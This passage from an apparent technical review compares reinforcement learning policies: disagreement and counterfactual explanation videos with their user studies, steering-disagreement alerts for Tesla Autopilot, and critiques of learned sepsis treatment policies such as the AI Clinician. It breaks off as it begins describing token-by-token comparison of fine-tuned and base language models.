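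The bound doesn't apply to every kind of distance. Two deterministic policies that steer at 10° and 11° are close in degrees, but their total variation is 1. If the Q-value changes by at most $L$ points per degree, a similar bound holds for Wasserstein distance, with $L$ times the distance replacing $\delta w$. With $L=0.2$, a distance of 1° and $\gamma=0.9$, the bound is 2 points. But next to a wall, one degree may determine whether the car hits it, and then $L$ is so large that the bound is useless.

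Conversely, a small difference in return doesn't mean that the policies act alike. At the depot, the agent and the alternative always choose different gates, so the total variation between them is as large as possible, but the choice doesn't affect the return. Two policies could even differ in every state they visit and get the same return, for example by driving round opposite sides of the same park. They could also make different mistakes that lower the return equally, or differ only in emergencies that neither has met yet.

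## Showing people what each policy would do next

Few people can judge a driving agent from a number, such as the 18 points it would have lost by carrying on instead of braking. They may find it easier to watch what each policy does from the same state. In *I Don't Think So*, Amitai and Amir (2021) presented DISAGREEMENTS, an algorithm that finds states where two agents choose different actions and makes short videos of what each does next. Their revised version, published under the same title (Amitai and Amir, 2022), adds a second experiment with people.

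### Running both agents from a disagreement

The algorithm needs both agents' Q-values and a simulator that can return to an earlier state. One agent leads, and the other, which the paper calls the disagreer, follows. Both always take the action with the highest Q-value.

1. The leader plays a game. In every state, the program also works out what the disagreer would do.
2. When the two actions differ, the program records the state and gives the disagreer control for a fixed number of steps, $h$.
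3. The program saves the states that the disagreer reaches, then resets the simulator to the disagreement.
4. The leader takes its own action and plays on until the next disagreement, where the disagreer again gets $h$ steps.
5. After ten games, the program pairs each of the disagreer's runs with the leader's next $h$ steps from the same state. It ranks the pairs and puts the best five in a video.
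6. The agents swap roles, and the program repeats the whole process.

The swap is needed because the leader determines which states the two agents reach. If a cautious driver leads, it may never get close enough to another car to show how a reckless driver would behave in that situation. Each comparison therefore produces two videos, one for each leader.

The disagreer's runs are a compromise between a one-step deviation and a permanent switch, since the alternative policy chooses the actions for only $h$ steps. If $h$ is too small, the run ends before the consequences appear, and if it is too large, the outcome may depend more on later decisions than on the disagreement. Amitai and Amir used 5 steps for Frogger, a game in which a frog crosses a road and then a river, and 10 for a motorway simulator. Their clips also include a few moments before the disagreement and show both agents on the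 same screen in rectangles of different colours.

### Choosing which disagreements to show

Ten games can contain far more disagreements than anyone would want to watch. In the 2021 version, Amitai and Amir first consider measuring how strongly the agents disagree in the state itself. They divide each action's rescaled Q-value by the sum over all actions to get a confidence $c(s,a)$. If the leader $L$ chooses $a_L$ and the disagreer $D$ chooses $a_D$, the measure is

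$$|c_L(s,a_L)-c_L(s,a_D)|+|c_D(s,a_D)-c_D(s,a_L)|.$$

The result is large when each agent's Q-values rate the other's action as poor. But those Q-values may be wrong, and the disagreement may not matter for long. Amitai and Amir give the example of overtaking a vehicle on the left or the right. Each agent might rate the other's side as a bad choice, yet a few steps later both cars could be in the same place in front of the vehicle, and the choice of side could have little or no effect on the rest of the drive.

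They therefore compare the states that the two agents reach after $h$ steps. Because different agents' Q-values may be on different scales, the 2022 version first rescales them to run from 0 to 1:

$$Q'(s,a)=\frac{Q(s,a)-\min Q}{\max Q-\min Q}.$$

The minimum and maximum cover all of that agent's states and actions. An agent's value for a state is its highest rescaled Q-value there, and $V(s)$ is the sum of the two agents' values. The importance of a disagreement is then

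$$I(s)=\left|V(s^L_{+h})-V(s^D_{+h})\right|,$$

where $s^L_{+h}$ and $s^D_{+h}$ are the states that the leader and the disagreer reach. If the two cars have met again by then, these are the same state and the importance is zero.

Suppose the agents value the leader's final state at 0.9 and 0.8, and the disagreer's at 0.3 and 0.2. The importance is $1.7-0.5=1.2$, out of a possible 2. If instead each agent values its own final state at 0.9 and the other's at 0.4, both sums are 1.3 and the importance is zero, even though the agents rank the two states in opposite order. The formula is good at finding moments when one agent ends up somewhere that both rate as worse. It can miss differences in preference, which would matter to someone choosing between a fast car and a cautious one.

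The formula also ignores what happens before the two policies' cars end up in the same state. Even if one car nearly hits a van while overtaking, the disagreement scores zero.

The rescaling has its own weakness, because it depends on each agent's most extreme Q-values. A difference of 1 point becomes 0.01 for an agent whose Q-values run from −90 to 10, but 0.1 for one whose Q-values run from 0 to 10, so the second agent's difference counts ten times as much in the sum. The 2021 version instead divides by the largest absolute Q-value. That works badly for an agent whose Q-values all lie between 90 and 100, because all its actions then score between 0.9 and 1. The two versions report identical Frogger results, so it is unclear which formula ranked the clips that people saw.

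Three rules keep the video varied:

- No two clips begin or end in the same state.
- The program drops a pair of runs if both agents are in the same state one step before the end.
- Two clips can share only a limited number of states, 3 in Frogger and 5 on the motorway.

### What viewers learned from the videos

For the first experiment, Amitai and Amir trained three Frogger agents. The expert trained for 2,000 games and scored 110,000 on average. A mid-range agent trained for half as long and scored 50,000. A third agent trained as long as the expert but was less able to see approaching cars, and scored 55,000.

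The researchers asked 74 people to pick the better agent in each of the three pairs. One group watched the two DISAGREEMENTS videos for each pair. The other group watched a separate video of each agent, made with a version of HIGHLIGHTS that selects states where the best action's Q-value is far above the second-best action's.

| Pair | Effect size in favour of DISAGREEMENTS | p-value |
|---|---|---|
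| Expert and limited vision | 0.488 | 0.00002 |
| Expert and mid-range | 0.486 | 0.00002 |
| Limited vision and mid-range | 0.244 | 0.018 |

The effect size is a rank-biserial correlation, which for right-or-wrong answers equals the difference between the groups' success rates. The DISAGREEMENTS group's success rate was therefore about 49 percentage points higher on both pairs with the expert, and about 24 points higher on the third pair.

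The written comments suggest one reason for these large differences. Several people in the HIGHLIGHTS group thought the expert seemed indecisive, probably because one clip showed its frog jumping between logs. They couldn't see what the other agent would have done in the same place.

However, some of the benefit may have come from the display rather than the choice of states, because the DISAGREEMENTS videos showed both agents together and, according to the 2021 version, ran more slowly to make this easier to follow. The correct answer for the third pair is also less certain than for the others, because a lead of 5,000 points over ten games could be luck.

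People in the two groups reported similar confidence and satisfaction, with no significant difference in either (p = 0.17 for satisfaction). Among those who picked the right agent, confidence was also about the same with both methods.

In the second experiment, 45 people judged three motorway agents with different goals. All had learned to avoid collisions. One was also rewarded for driving fast with a clear lane ahead, another for keeping its distance from nearby vehicles, and the third for driving fast in the right-hand lane. Participants decided which agent in a pair showed more of a given trait, and each participant judged two pairs with each kind of video.

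DISAGREEMENTS led to significantly more correct answers than HIGHLIGHTS for the distance-keeping agent and the right-hand-lane agent (p = 0.014). Most of that gain arose because all the HIGHLIGHTS clips of the distance-keeping agent happened to show it in the right-hand lane, so it looked as if it preferred to be there.

In the other pair, DISAGREEMENTS did worse on one question, though not significantly (p = 0.187). In its clips, the clear-lane agent had no vehicles in its lane, so it drove faster than the right-hand-lane agent and seemed to give less weight to distance. Five clips are a small sample of an agent's behavior and can give the wrong impression whichever method selects them.

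Most participants said the two methods were equally helpful. Among the rest, more people found DISAGREEMENTS helpful and free of irrelevant material, but more found HIGHLIGHTS pleasing to watch. There is fairly strong evidence that disagreement videos help people find the better agent in Frogger, but weak evidence that they reveal an agent's aims.

### Separating preference from ability

Gajcin and colleagues look for disagreements that come from different preferences, not from a lack of skill. They collect disagreements in the same way as Amitai and Amir, then keep only those that meet three conditions:

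- **Both agents are confident.** The program turns each agent's Q-values in the disagreement state into probabilities with the softmax function, which gives higher values larger shares. The average of the two agents' highest probabilities must exceed 0.8.
- **They value the disagreement state about equally.** On a scale from 0 to 1, $|V_A(s)-V_B(s)|$ must be below 0.1.
- **They value their own outcomes about equally.** If $o_A$ and $o_B$ are the states that the agents reach after following their own policies, $|V_A(o_A)-V_B(o_B)|$ must also be below 0.1.

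The third condition compares the value each agent gives its own final state, so a disagreement can pass when the agents reach different outcomes that are equally good by their own standards. A disagreement fails if one agent values its final state much less than the other values its own, since this suggests a lack of skill.

The first condition depends on the scale of the rewards. For the car that braked in the city street, the Q-values of 8.1, 8.01 and −9.8 give braking a softmax probability of about 0.52, so the agent doesn't count as confident. If every reward were 100 times larger, the probability would be above 0.999, although the car would drive the same way. Anyone using the method would have to choose the threshold to suit the reward scale.

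Gajcin and colleagues tested it in a simulator where a car has to merge into a lane that contains another vehicle. A cautious agent, whose reward ignored progress along the road, merged behind the vehicle. The researchers then trained agents with weights on progress from 1 to 4, and compared each one with the cautious agent, with a second copy trained in the same way, and with an agent that had trained for only a tenth as long. The table gives the number of disagreements that met all three conditions, out of the total:

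| Weight on progress | Compared with the cautious agent | Compared with a second copy | Compared with the undertrained agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 1,490 | 0 of 2,910 | 0 of 2,691 |
| 2 | 182 of 2,779 | 0 of 2,000 | 0 of 2,001 |
| 3 | 216 of 2,464 | 0 of 1,843 | 0 of 2,006 |
| 4 | 927 of 2,756 | 0 of 2,000 | 0 of 3,000 |

The method gave the right answer every time. The agent with a weight of 1 still merged behind the vehicle, as the cautious agent did, while the other three sped up and merged in front. The second column also shows that raw counts can mislead, because two agents with the same reward and the same amount of training disagreed thousands of times.

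This is good evidence that the conditions work in one simple task. But they rely on the agents' own estimates, so a weak agent that greatly overvalued its outcomes could be mistaken for one with different preferences.

The program finds features that differ significantly between the two agents' outcomes and lists them in a sentence. For the cautious agent, it reported a preference for smaller values of x, y, h and v and a larger value of u. This explanation needs more work because, although an engineer could figure out that a smaller v means driving more slowly, most passengers couldn't. Gajcin and colleagues did not test whether these explanations help people.

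### One agent and its second choice

A similar comparison is possible with only one trained agent. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) presents COViz, which shows what would have happened if the agent had taken its second-best action. The program makes the agent take that action once, lets it follow its own policy for a few more steps, then resets the simulator. In a driving simulation, the viewer sees the real car and a red rectangle that moves away from it, showing the path the car would have taken.

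The deviation lasts only one step, so the agent can often undo it. A car forced to move left instead of staying in its lane may move straight back. For this reason, the two paths looked almost identical when Amitai and colleagues chose states by the gap between Q-values. They chose states by the last-state formula instead, using only the agent's own values. They suggest that a future version could force several alternative actions in a row.

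A video shows where an action leads but not which part of the outcome the agent's training rewarded. Amitai and colleagues therefore also tried reward decomposition, which splits a Q-value into one part for each type of reward:

$$Q(s,a)=\sum_c Q_c(s,a).$$

In the motorway simulator, a bar chart showed how much of an action's Q-value came from changing lanes, driving fast and being in the right-hand lane.

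They trained three agents with different weights on these rewards and asked people which of two rewards mattered more to each agent. In the first study, 115 people each used one type of explanation, or watched clips without any. In the second, 49 people used all three types. The average percentages of correct answers were very similar:

| Explanation | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Clips alone | 31 | not tested |
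| COViz | 42 | 40 |
| Reward decomposition | 45 | 48 |
| Both together | 64 | 63 |

Combining COViz with reward decomposition was significantly better than either explanation alone in both studies, and the two did not differ significantly from each other. In the second study the combination always came last, so practice may have helped, but practice can't explain the result of the first study. In the first study, the benefit was largest for an agent with rewards for both changing lanes and driving in the right-hand lane. Those rewards are hard to tell apart in a video, because the car has to change lanes to reach the right-hand lane.

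The scores for the single explanations are less impressive. Both were below 50 per cent, which is what guessing would have scored if each question offered only two answers, though Amitai and colleagues describe them as better than guessing. In another test, with states drawn at random from the agent's drives, the single explanations were less useful than a coin toss when the state was uninformative.

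Of the 49 participants, 28 ranked COViz first, although it was not the explanation that helped them most. The combination came last for 26, and one participant called it "too confusing". Amitai and colleagues suspect that many people found it mentally tiring, and they propose letting users choose how much to see at once.

### When a complete description is better

An explanation can also describe a policy in writing or as a diagram. If people already know another policy, the description could list only the differences between the two, which should make it shorter. In *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez tested whether such a description is easier to use than a complete one.

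Participants first memorised how a player called Alice moves through a maze. She goes up in the lower half and down in the upper half, and stays put if something blocks her way. They then used a decision tree, a diagram of yes-or-no questions that lead to an action, to predict another player's next move. Every branch ended in an action in the complete version of the tree, while some branches in the contrastive version ended in "same as Alice".

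The researchers varied the size of both trees. Small ones had four or five endings and large ones had nine or ten. After excluding 36 of 87 people who failed the practice questions, they compared how long people took and how hard they found the task:

| Complete tree | Contrastive tree | Response time | Difficulty rating | Correct with complete tree (%) | Correct with contrastive tree (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
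| Small | Small | No significant difference | Complete easier | 86 | 80 |
| Small | Large | Complete faster | Complete easier | 83 | 72 |
| Large | Small | No significant difference | No significant difference | 84 | 92 |
| Large | Large | Complete faster | No significant difference | 90 | 80 |

None of the differences in accuracy was significant. The contrastive tree was never significantly better on any measure, even when it was about half the size of the complete tree.

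The likely reason is that it requires an extra step. After reaching "same as Alice", people still have to recall her rule and apply it to the position in front of them. Halfway through, 98 per cent correctly answered a question about her rule, so forgetting was probably not the main problem. But they had learned the rule only minutes earlier. Drivers who compare a car with their own habits may find this step much easier. The complete trees also had to be small enough to fit on a screen. With hundreds of branches, a list of differences would probably work better, as the researchers suspect.

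These results are compatible with the Frogger study because the tasks were different. People choosing between two agents can ignore everything the agents have in common, but to predict an agent's next move, they need to know what it does in every situation, including those where it behaves as expected.

### Newer studies

People who give an agent feedback need to know whether the resulting update improved it. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) studied this with 280 people and an agent that collected coloured balls on a grid while avoiding lava. In each of five rounds, participants corrected the agent's moves, and the program chose the ready-made policy that best matched their corrections. Most groups then watched the old and new policies side by side and decided whether to keep the update.

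One group saw the two policies compared on the board where its members had given feedback, another on a random board, and a third on the board where the policies' scores differed most. A fourth group saw no comparison and received every update automatically. In that group, 65 per cent of updates improved the average score over 18 boards.

The group that saw the board with the largest difference made the most correct decisions, judged by the average over all 18 boards. Its advantage was greatest when the update had made the agent worse, when it chose correctly 72.7 per cent of the time, compared with 42.0 per cent for the group that saw the feedback board. People who saw the feedback board were better at judging performance on that board alone. When the update had improved the agent, they judged this correctly 89.8 per cent of the time, compared with 77.7 per cent for the largest-difference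 group.

Satisfaction again did not reflect these differences. Average ratings were 4.98 for the feedback board, 4.90 for the largest difference and 4.61 for a random board, and did not differ significantly. At the end, participants could play for a bonus themselves or let the agent play. Those in the largest-difference group chose the agent more often than those who saw random boards, but only marginally more often than the other two groups.

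The study supports the main idea behind DISAGREEMENTS, with more people and a different task. But showing people the largest difference can mislead them. If an update scores 1 point higher on 17 boards and 6 points lower on one, it is better on average, but the method would show the one board where it is worse. Solomon and colleagues could also calculate the true score on every board, which is impossible when nobody has a reliable measure of what the user wants.

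Whether people had the alternative in mind also matters. In Winikoff's experiment, 104 people judged a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone. Participants preferred contrastive explanations in two of the six scenarios and full explanations in two others. In one scenario where they preferred the full explanation, the contrastive explanation said why the robot used a spatula instead of tossing the pancake, but left out that the pancake was ready to turn. Winikoff suggests that people may never have expected a toss.

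Participants trusted both systems more with contrastive explanations than with full ones, with median ratings out of 5 of 3.5 versus 3.0 for the robot and 3.67 versus 3.17 for the drone. Neither type of explanation led to significantly more trust than no explanation. Trust is also a poor substitute for understanding, because an explanation that raised trust in a faulty robot would do harm.

Testing understanding directly is difficult. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that counterfactual explanations commonly include the answer to the test question. Someone who has just watched two cars separate at a junction can report what each does there without understanding either policy. A better test would ask about states the person has not seen.

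Comparisons become harder still when an agent works with a person, because a simulator can't reset the person. In *SWE-WhatIf*, Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) studied coding agents, language models that write and edit software. They built a simulated user from each participant's recorded session, then replayed part of the session with three agents for up to three turns each. The 16 participants marked 49 per cent of the simulated replies as sounding like them and 13 per cent as not like them.

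Before watching, participants predicted how they would rank the agents, and afterwards they ranked them without knowing which was which. Fourteen changed their ranking, and ten changed their first choice. These counts are close to what chance would produce. Two unrelated rankings of three agents differ five times out of six and have different first choices two times out of three, so about 13 people would have changed their ranking and about 11 their first choice. The changes show that the predictions were poor, but they don't show that the new rankings were right.

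On average, participants ranked the smaller model in each set higher than they had predicted, and 12 of them concluded that a smaller, cheaper model was good enough for their session.

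## Disagreement as a warning in driving and intensive care

A system can also compare policies while an agent is at work. If a second policy would do something very different in the same state, a person can look more closely before anything goes wrong. The person doesn't need to understand either policy, and the second policy doesn't need to be better than the first.

### A second opinion on steering

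In *Arguing Machines*, Fridman, Ding and colleagues (2017) tried this with the first generation of Tesla's Autopilot, which kept a car in its lane while the driver stayed ready to take over. They could record how Autopilot steered but not how it reached its decisions. They trained a separate neural network to predict a steering angle from video of the road, and compared the predicted angle with Autopilot's.

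The network learned from 420 hours of Autopilot driving in 16 Teslas. Most of that driving was nearly straight, so the researchers picked about 100,000 frames that covered angles from −10° to 10° more evenly. The comparison then has four steps:

1. Limit both steering angles to the range from −10° to 10° and divide by 10.
2. Take the difference between them in each video frame.
3. Add up the differences over one second, or 30 frames.
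4. Alert the driver if the total exceeds a threshold. A threshold of 10 worked best.

If the differences are absolute values, a total of 10 means the angles were 3.3° apart on average over one second. The limit in the first step is a form of action scaling. It hides some disagreements because angles of 12° and 40° count as the same.

The data contained 6,500 disengagements, moments when the driver took control or Autopilot returned it. Fridman and colleagues drew test windows evenly from ordinary driving and from the periods around disengagements, which ran from five seconds before to one second after. The method classified 90.4 per cent of the windows correctly. The calculation in the body of the paper shows that this figure is an average over both kinds of window, although the abstract describes it as the share of difficult disengagements that the method predicted. The paper gives no separate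 false alarm rate, only a mean error of 9.6 per cent across false alarms and misses.

That error rate would cause more trouble on the road than in the test, where half the windows came from disengagements. The periods around disengagements make up only about 11 of the full 420 hours. If false alarms and misses both ran at 9.6 per cent, a driver would get nearly six minutes of false warnings per hour, and only about a fifth of the total warning time would be near a disengagement. Some false alarms might still mark difficult moments that Autopilot happened to handle. Some disengagements were also probably routine, because they happened about every four minutes and drivers also take over to leave the road.

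The second network learned by copying Autopilot's steering, so it is not very independent of Autopilot and may share some of its mistakes. A large gap between the two steering angles may often mean that the scene was unlike the training data. That is useful to know, but it doesn't show which angle was right.

Fridman and colleagues also installed the system in a Tesla Model S, where it showed a warning within a fifth of a second. In a rush-hour demonstration, it seemed to alert the driver to several difficult situations, but the researchers did not measure whether the warnings improved drivers' reactions.

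Their other test used ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The main system, an image-recognition network called ResNet-50, was checked against an older one, VGG-16. The networks' first choices differed on 23.3 per cent of the images. The table compares sending those images to people with sending the same number of randomly chosen images. A top-5 error means the correct label is not among a network's five best guesses.

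| Method | Top-1 error (%) | Top-5 error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 alone | 25.2 | 8.0 |
| Both networks combined, no people | 24.4 | 7.8 |
| People check random images | 19.3 | 6.2 |
| People check disputed images | 10.7 | 2.8 |

The last two rows assume that people never make a mistake. If they mislabelled 5 per cent of the disputed images, the top-5 error would be about 4.0 per cent instead of 2.8. If they mislabelled more than about 22 per cent, the result would be worse than using ResNet-50 alone, because ResNet-50 made a top-5 error on about 22 per cent of those images. The comparison also missed 35 per cent of ResNet-50's top-5 errors, because both networks made the same wrong first choice on those images.

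### Comparing treatments only where doctors differ

In intensive care, the natural comparison for a learned treatment policy is what doctors do. But nobody can return a patient to an earlier state to try another treatment, so the only evidence is usually a record of the treatments doctors chose and what happened afterwards.

*Identifying Decision Points for Safe and Interpretable Reinforcement Learning in Hypotension Treatment* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) compares policies only at decision points, which are states where doctors treated similar patients differently. Doctors can treat hypotension, or low blood pressure, with intravenous fluids, with vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure, mainly by narrowing the blood vessels), with both or with neither. If they gave only fluids to every patient in a certain condition, the records can't show what vasopressors would have done,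 so the paper doesn't compare policies there.

They measure the similarity of two patient states, $x$ and $x'$, as

$$k(x,x')=\exp\left(-\|w\odot(x-x')\|^2\right),$$

where $w$ gives each measurement a weight. The program learns the weights by predicting doctors' treatments, so a measurement counts for more if doctors seem to act on it. Two states are neighbours if their similarity is at least 0.95. A treatment is valid in a state if at least 20 of its neighbours received it, and a state with more than one valid treatment is a decision point.

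Suppose 300 neighbours received nothing, 45 received fluids and 6 received vasopressors. The state is a decision point, but only between fluids and nothing, because six cases are too few to say much about vasopressors.

The program then groups the decision points into clusters. It splits a cluster if the patients who received different treatments also differed too much in their measurements, since those differences might explain the doctors' choices. It drops all other states from the patients' histories and works out a policy for the clusters alone.

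With records of 11,739 intensive care stays, this produced 33 clusters, few enough for a doctor to check every recommendation. Zhang and colleagues tried three definitions of reward, and the resulting policies were similar to each other and fairly close to what doctors did. The policies' estimated values were −0.93 or −0.94, compared with −1.11 for the doctors, but the researchers gave no confidence intervals.

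As with the therapy records, the main weakness is that doctors may have acted on information missing from the data, such as how a patient looked or what the family wanted. Having specialists read all 33 recommendations partly addresses this, because they can point out where such a hidden reason is likely.

### Offering a range of treatments

Even at a real decision point, the data may not clearly favour one treatment. *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (Liu, Greenstein and colleagues, 2021) therefore sorts the possible treatments into accepted, rejected and unobserved. In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, and the main treatments include fluids and vasopressors.

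Their model has 200 patient states and 30 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. It estimates the Q-value of each combination 100 times, using a different random resample of the patients each time. It rejects a combination if its Q-values are significantly lower than those of the best combination, at 99 per cent confidence, and accepts the others. Combinations that doctors never used in that state count as unobserved. For one patient, the best option for the next four hours was 500 to 960 millilitres of fluid without vasopressors, and the display showed which other doses were acceptable.

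A range like this makes warnings more useful, because the doctor gets one only when the chosen dose falls outside the range, rather than whenever it differs from the policy's dose. However, the model rejected 69.9 per cent of doctors' actual decisions. Adding a reward for short-term improvement lowered this to 64.0 per cent, which is still far too many for the warnings to be useful.

Part of the problem may be the statistical test. It treats the 100 estimates as separate observations, so making 1,000 estimates would make even smaller differences statistically significant without any more patients. Resampling also can't reveal a bias present in all the records. Liu and colleagues found such a bias. Their model rated a policy of almost no treatment about as highly as the doctors' own decisions.

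They trace this to states that combine very sick patients with healthier ones. The sicker patients receive more treatment and die more often, so the model learns that less treatment is better for everyone in the state. Liu and colleagues reduced the problem by choosing states whose patients had more similar conditions and treatments, but some differences remained.

### The AI Clinician

The best-known learned policy for sepsis had the same problem. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues trained it on about 17,000 intensive care admissions (*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, 2018). It sorts patients into 750 states and recommends one of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses every four hours. The reward is 100 points if the patient survives for 90 days and −100 if not.

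The researchers then compared its recommendations with doctors' doses in 79,073 admissions to other hospitals. Mortality was lowest among patients whose doses matched the recommendations and rose as doses got further above or below them. *Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports a similar pattern for a later policy and suggests that following it could improve survival.

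That conclusion doesn't follow, because a patient's condition affects both the dose and the chance of survival. A factor that affects both the treatment and the outcome is called a confounder. Doctors may give very sick patients unusual doses, which are less likely to match a policy's recommendation, and these patients are also more likely to die. The invented figures below show the effect for 1,000 patients:

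| | Stable patients: deaths | Very sick patients: deaths | All patients: deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dose matched the policy's | 36 of 720 (5%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | 46 of 740 (6%) |
| Dose differed | 9 of 180 (5%) | 40 of 80 (50%) | 49 of 260 (19%) |

Matching the policy makes no difference to either group, but overall mortality is three times as high when the doses differ from the policy's. A policy of never giving any drugs would probably also do well on this test, because the patients who received none were generally the healthiest.

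Komorowski and colleagues also estimated the policy's value by importance sampling, which gives more weight to patients whose doctors acted as the policy would have. With $\pi$ for the learned policy and $\mu$ for the doctors', the weight of one patient's history is

$$w=\prod_t\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\mu(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$

If the learned policy always takes the same action in a given state, the product is zero whenever the doctor departs from it even once. Suppose a patient's history has 13 decisions and the doctor agrees with the policy 70 per cent of the time, independently at each step. Only about 1 per cent of such histories would match the policy at every step. *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019) reports that for one sepsis policy, a group of 3,855 patients provided only as much evidence as a few dozen matching ones.

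Komorowski and colleagues estimated a median value of 84.5 for the AI Clinician and 56.9 for the doctors, on a scale from −100 to 100. But in most of their 500 models, even giving no drugs at all scored higher than the doctors, as Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) noticed in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. Jeter and colleagues argued that the evaluation counts patients who died despite good care against the doctors, but ignores them when scoring the AI if it would have treated them differently.

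In their reply, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), Komorowski and colleagues agreed that the no-drug score reflected only the healthiest patients. They denied that this explained the AI Clinician's score, because the policy recommends more vasopressors than doctors give. This fairly answers the charge that the policy avoids treatment, but it doesn't show that the patients whose treatment happened to match the policy were typical. They also accepted that little can be learned from cases where the policy and the doctors differ, and those cases matter most.

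Jeter and colleagues' own experiment is weaker evidence. They trained a different model on 5,366 patients and showed one patient whose low blood pressure it left untreated for hours. Komorowski and colleagues reasonably objected that a single case from another model is not evidence about the AI Clinician. They also stressed that the AI Clinician was "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device.

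Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, found that learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. The policies favoured this option, which doctors had hardly ever tried, because nearly all such patients in the records had received aggressive treatment and many had died.

They also retrained one simplified policy four times, changing only the random starting point for sorting patients into 100 states. The new policies matched the original on 26 per cent of treatments, so a doctor who disagreed with one version might have agreed with another.

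### Reading the patients' records

In *Trajectory Inspection*, Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020) rebuilt the AI Clinician from its published code and looked for states where it recommended much more aggressive treatment than doctors gave, or predicted much better outcomes than patients had. They then used the model to simulate what would happen to a patient under its own policy and compared the result with the patient's medical notes.

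One patient was recovering well from heart bypass surgery. Doctors most often gave patients in that state 30 millilitres of fluid and no vasopressors. The policy recommended 848 millilitres plus a vasopressor, which would probably have increased her risk of fluid in the lungs.

The policy recommended a treatment that doctors had chosen only six of the 632 times the state occurred in the training data. All six patients survived, while 13 of the 161 who received the most common treatment died. But if the two treatments were equally good, all six patients would still survive about 60 per cent of the time.

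Ji and colleagues found more cases like this when they examined the 100 states where doctors had most rarely chosen the treatment the policy recommended. In 99 of them, doctors most often gave no vasopressors, but the policy recommended them in 87, and in large doses in 49. These states made up about a quarter of the training data. Komorowski and colleagues had excluded treatments with fewer than five cases in a state, but that threshold was evidently too low.

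The other patient had advanced lung cancer and died. In all five simulated runs the patient survived, and two runs ended after only four hours. Fluids and vasopressors can't cure lung cancer, so the prediction was not credible. Part of the cause was that records stopped after 20 steps, and the training data treated a patient who was still in intensive care at that point as having left. The model therefore learned that even critically ill patients might leave at any moment.

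Komorowski and colleagues had defended their model by showing that simulated stays lasted 14.5 steps on average, almost exactly as long as real ones. Ji and colleagues looked at the whole distribution of lengths and found that short stays were much too common in the simulations. In their version, patients were still on vasopressors at the end of 53 per cent of the simulated stays they survived, compared with 5 per cent in the training data.

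Reading a few records can't measure how often a policy is wrong, and Ji and colleagues chose records that looked suspicious. The study is convincing because they followed up each oddity with a count over the whole dataset.

### Newer treatment policies

Later work has better safeguards, but the same difficulties remain. *Severity-stratified vasopressor-escalation strategies in septic shock* shows how much it matters to score a policy on patients it was not trained on. The study estimated mortality at 47.3 per cent under doctors' decisions. A learned policy appeared to reduce this to 27.9 per cent when scored on its training data, but only to 37.9 per cent when scored on other patients. Using a single one of the three strategies for every patient did about as well, at 37.0 per cent.

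The OVISS study, published in 2025, used reinforcement learning to decide when patients in septic shock should start vasopressin, a second vasopressor. *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock* reports that the learned policy started vasopressin at a median dose of the first drug, norepinephrine, of 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute, whereas doctors had waited until 0.37. *ABC'S of AI* urges caution about the estimated reduction in deaths, because it is larger than randomised trials suggest. In those trials, vasopressin and similar drugs lowered the risk of death by about 5 per cent, a result also compatible with no effect.

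*Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* describes a trial that tests the timing directly. Its 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho alternate between an early and a late threshold for starting vasopressin. The thresholds are equivalent to 0.1 and 0.4 micrograms of norepinephrine, and the OVISS policy and the doctors' usual practice both fall between them. Because the hospital's schedule determines the recommended threshold, neither threshold should systematically get sicker patients. The trial should show whether starting earlier saves lives, though it won't test the OVISS policy itself.

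*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) studied a system that finds similar past patients and recommends the treatment with the lowest mortality among them. Its recommendations were better overall than doctors' decisions, as estimated by importance sampling. But they were significantly less beneficial in cases where the plausible treatments varied widely, and may have been worse than the doctors' decisions there. This is a problem for comparing policies at decision points, because the cases where plausible treatments vary widely are also the ones where doctors have a real choice.

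The researchers then gave 228 critical care physicians several difficult cases, some with advice from the system and one without. Five experts had rated every possible treatment beforehand:

| Advice | Physicians chose a top-rated treatment (%) | Result of always following the advice (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1 | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3 | 31.8 |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9 | 31.2 |
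| One to three options to avoid | 42.9 | 43.2 |

Physicians given a single recommendation did significantly better than those given a list of options to avoid, but their advantage over physicians without advice was not quite significant (p = 0.077). A short list of options was therefore no better than a single recommendation, although this comparison doesn't directly test the wider ranges that Liu and colleagues propose. Some physicians were frustrated when the system suggested very different treatments with similar confidence.

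The single recommendation was usually poor, but physicians often did not follow it exactly. When it was poor, 39 per cent chose a treatment one step away from it, compared with 26 per cent of physicians without advice. Those who moved one step away chose a top-rated treatment far more often than those who moved further. Physicians who saw a recommendation also chose that exact treatment more often than physicians without advice did, whether it was good or bad. Seven participants wrote that the advice made them think harder about the patient or reassess the case, and five of them had seen a single recommendation.

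## Comparing language models token by token

A language model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time. The state is the text so far, including the user's question, and the action is the next token. Unlike a patient, a language model can go back to an earlier state, because a program can give it the same text again. The original agent is a fine-tuned model, which developers made by training a base model further for some purpose such as answering questions. The obvious alternative policy is that base model.

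The comparison works as follows:

1. One of the two models writes a response.
2. The program gives the same text to the other model, which assigns a probability to every possible next token at each position.
3. At each position, the program records the rank and probability that the other model gives the token in the text, or the KL divergence between the two models' probabilities.

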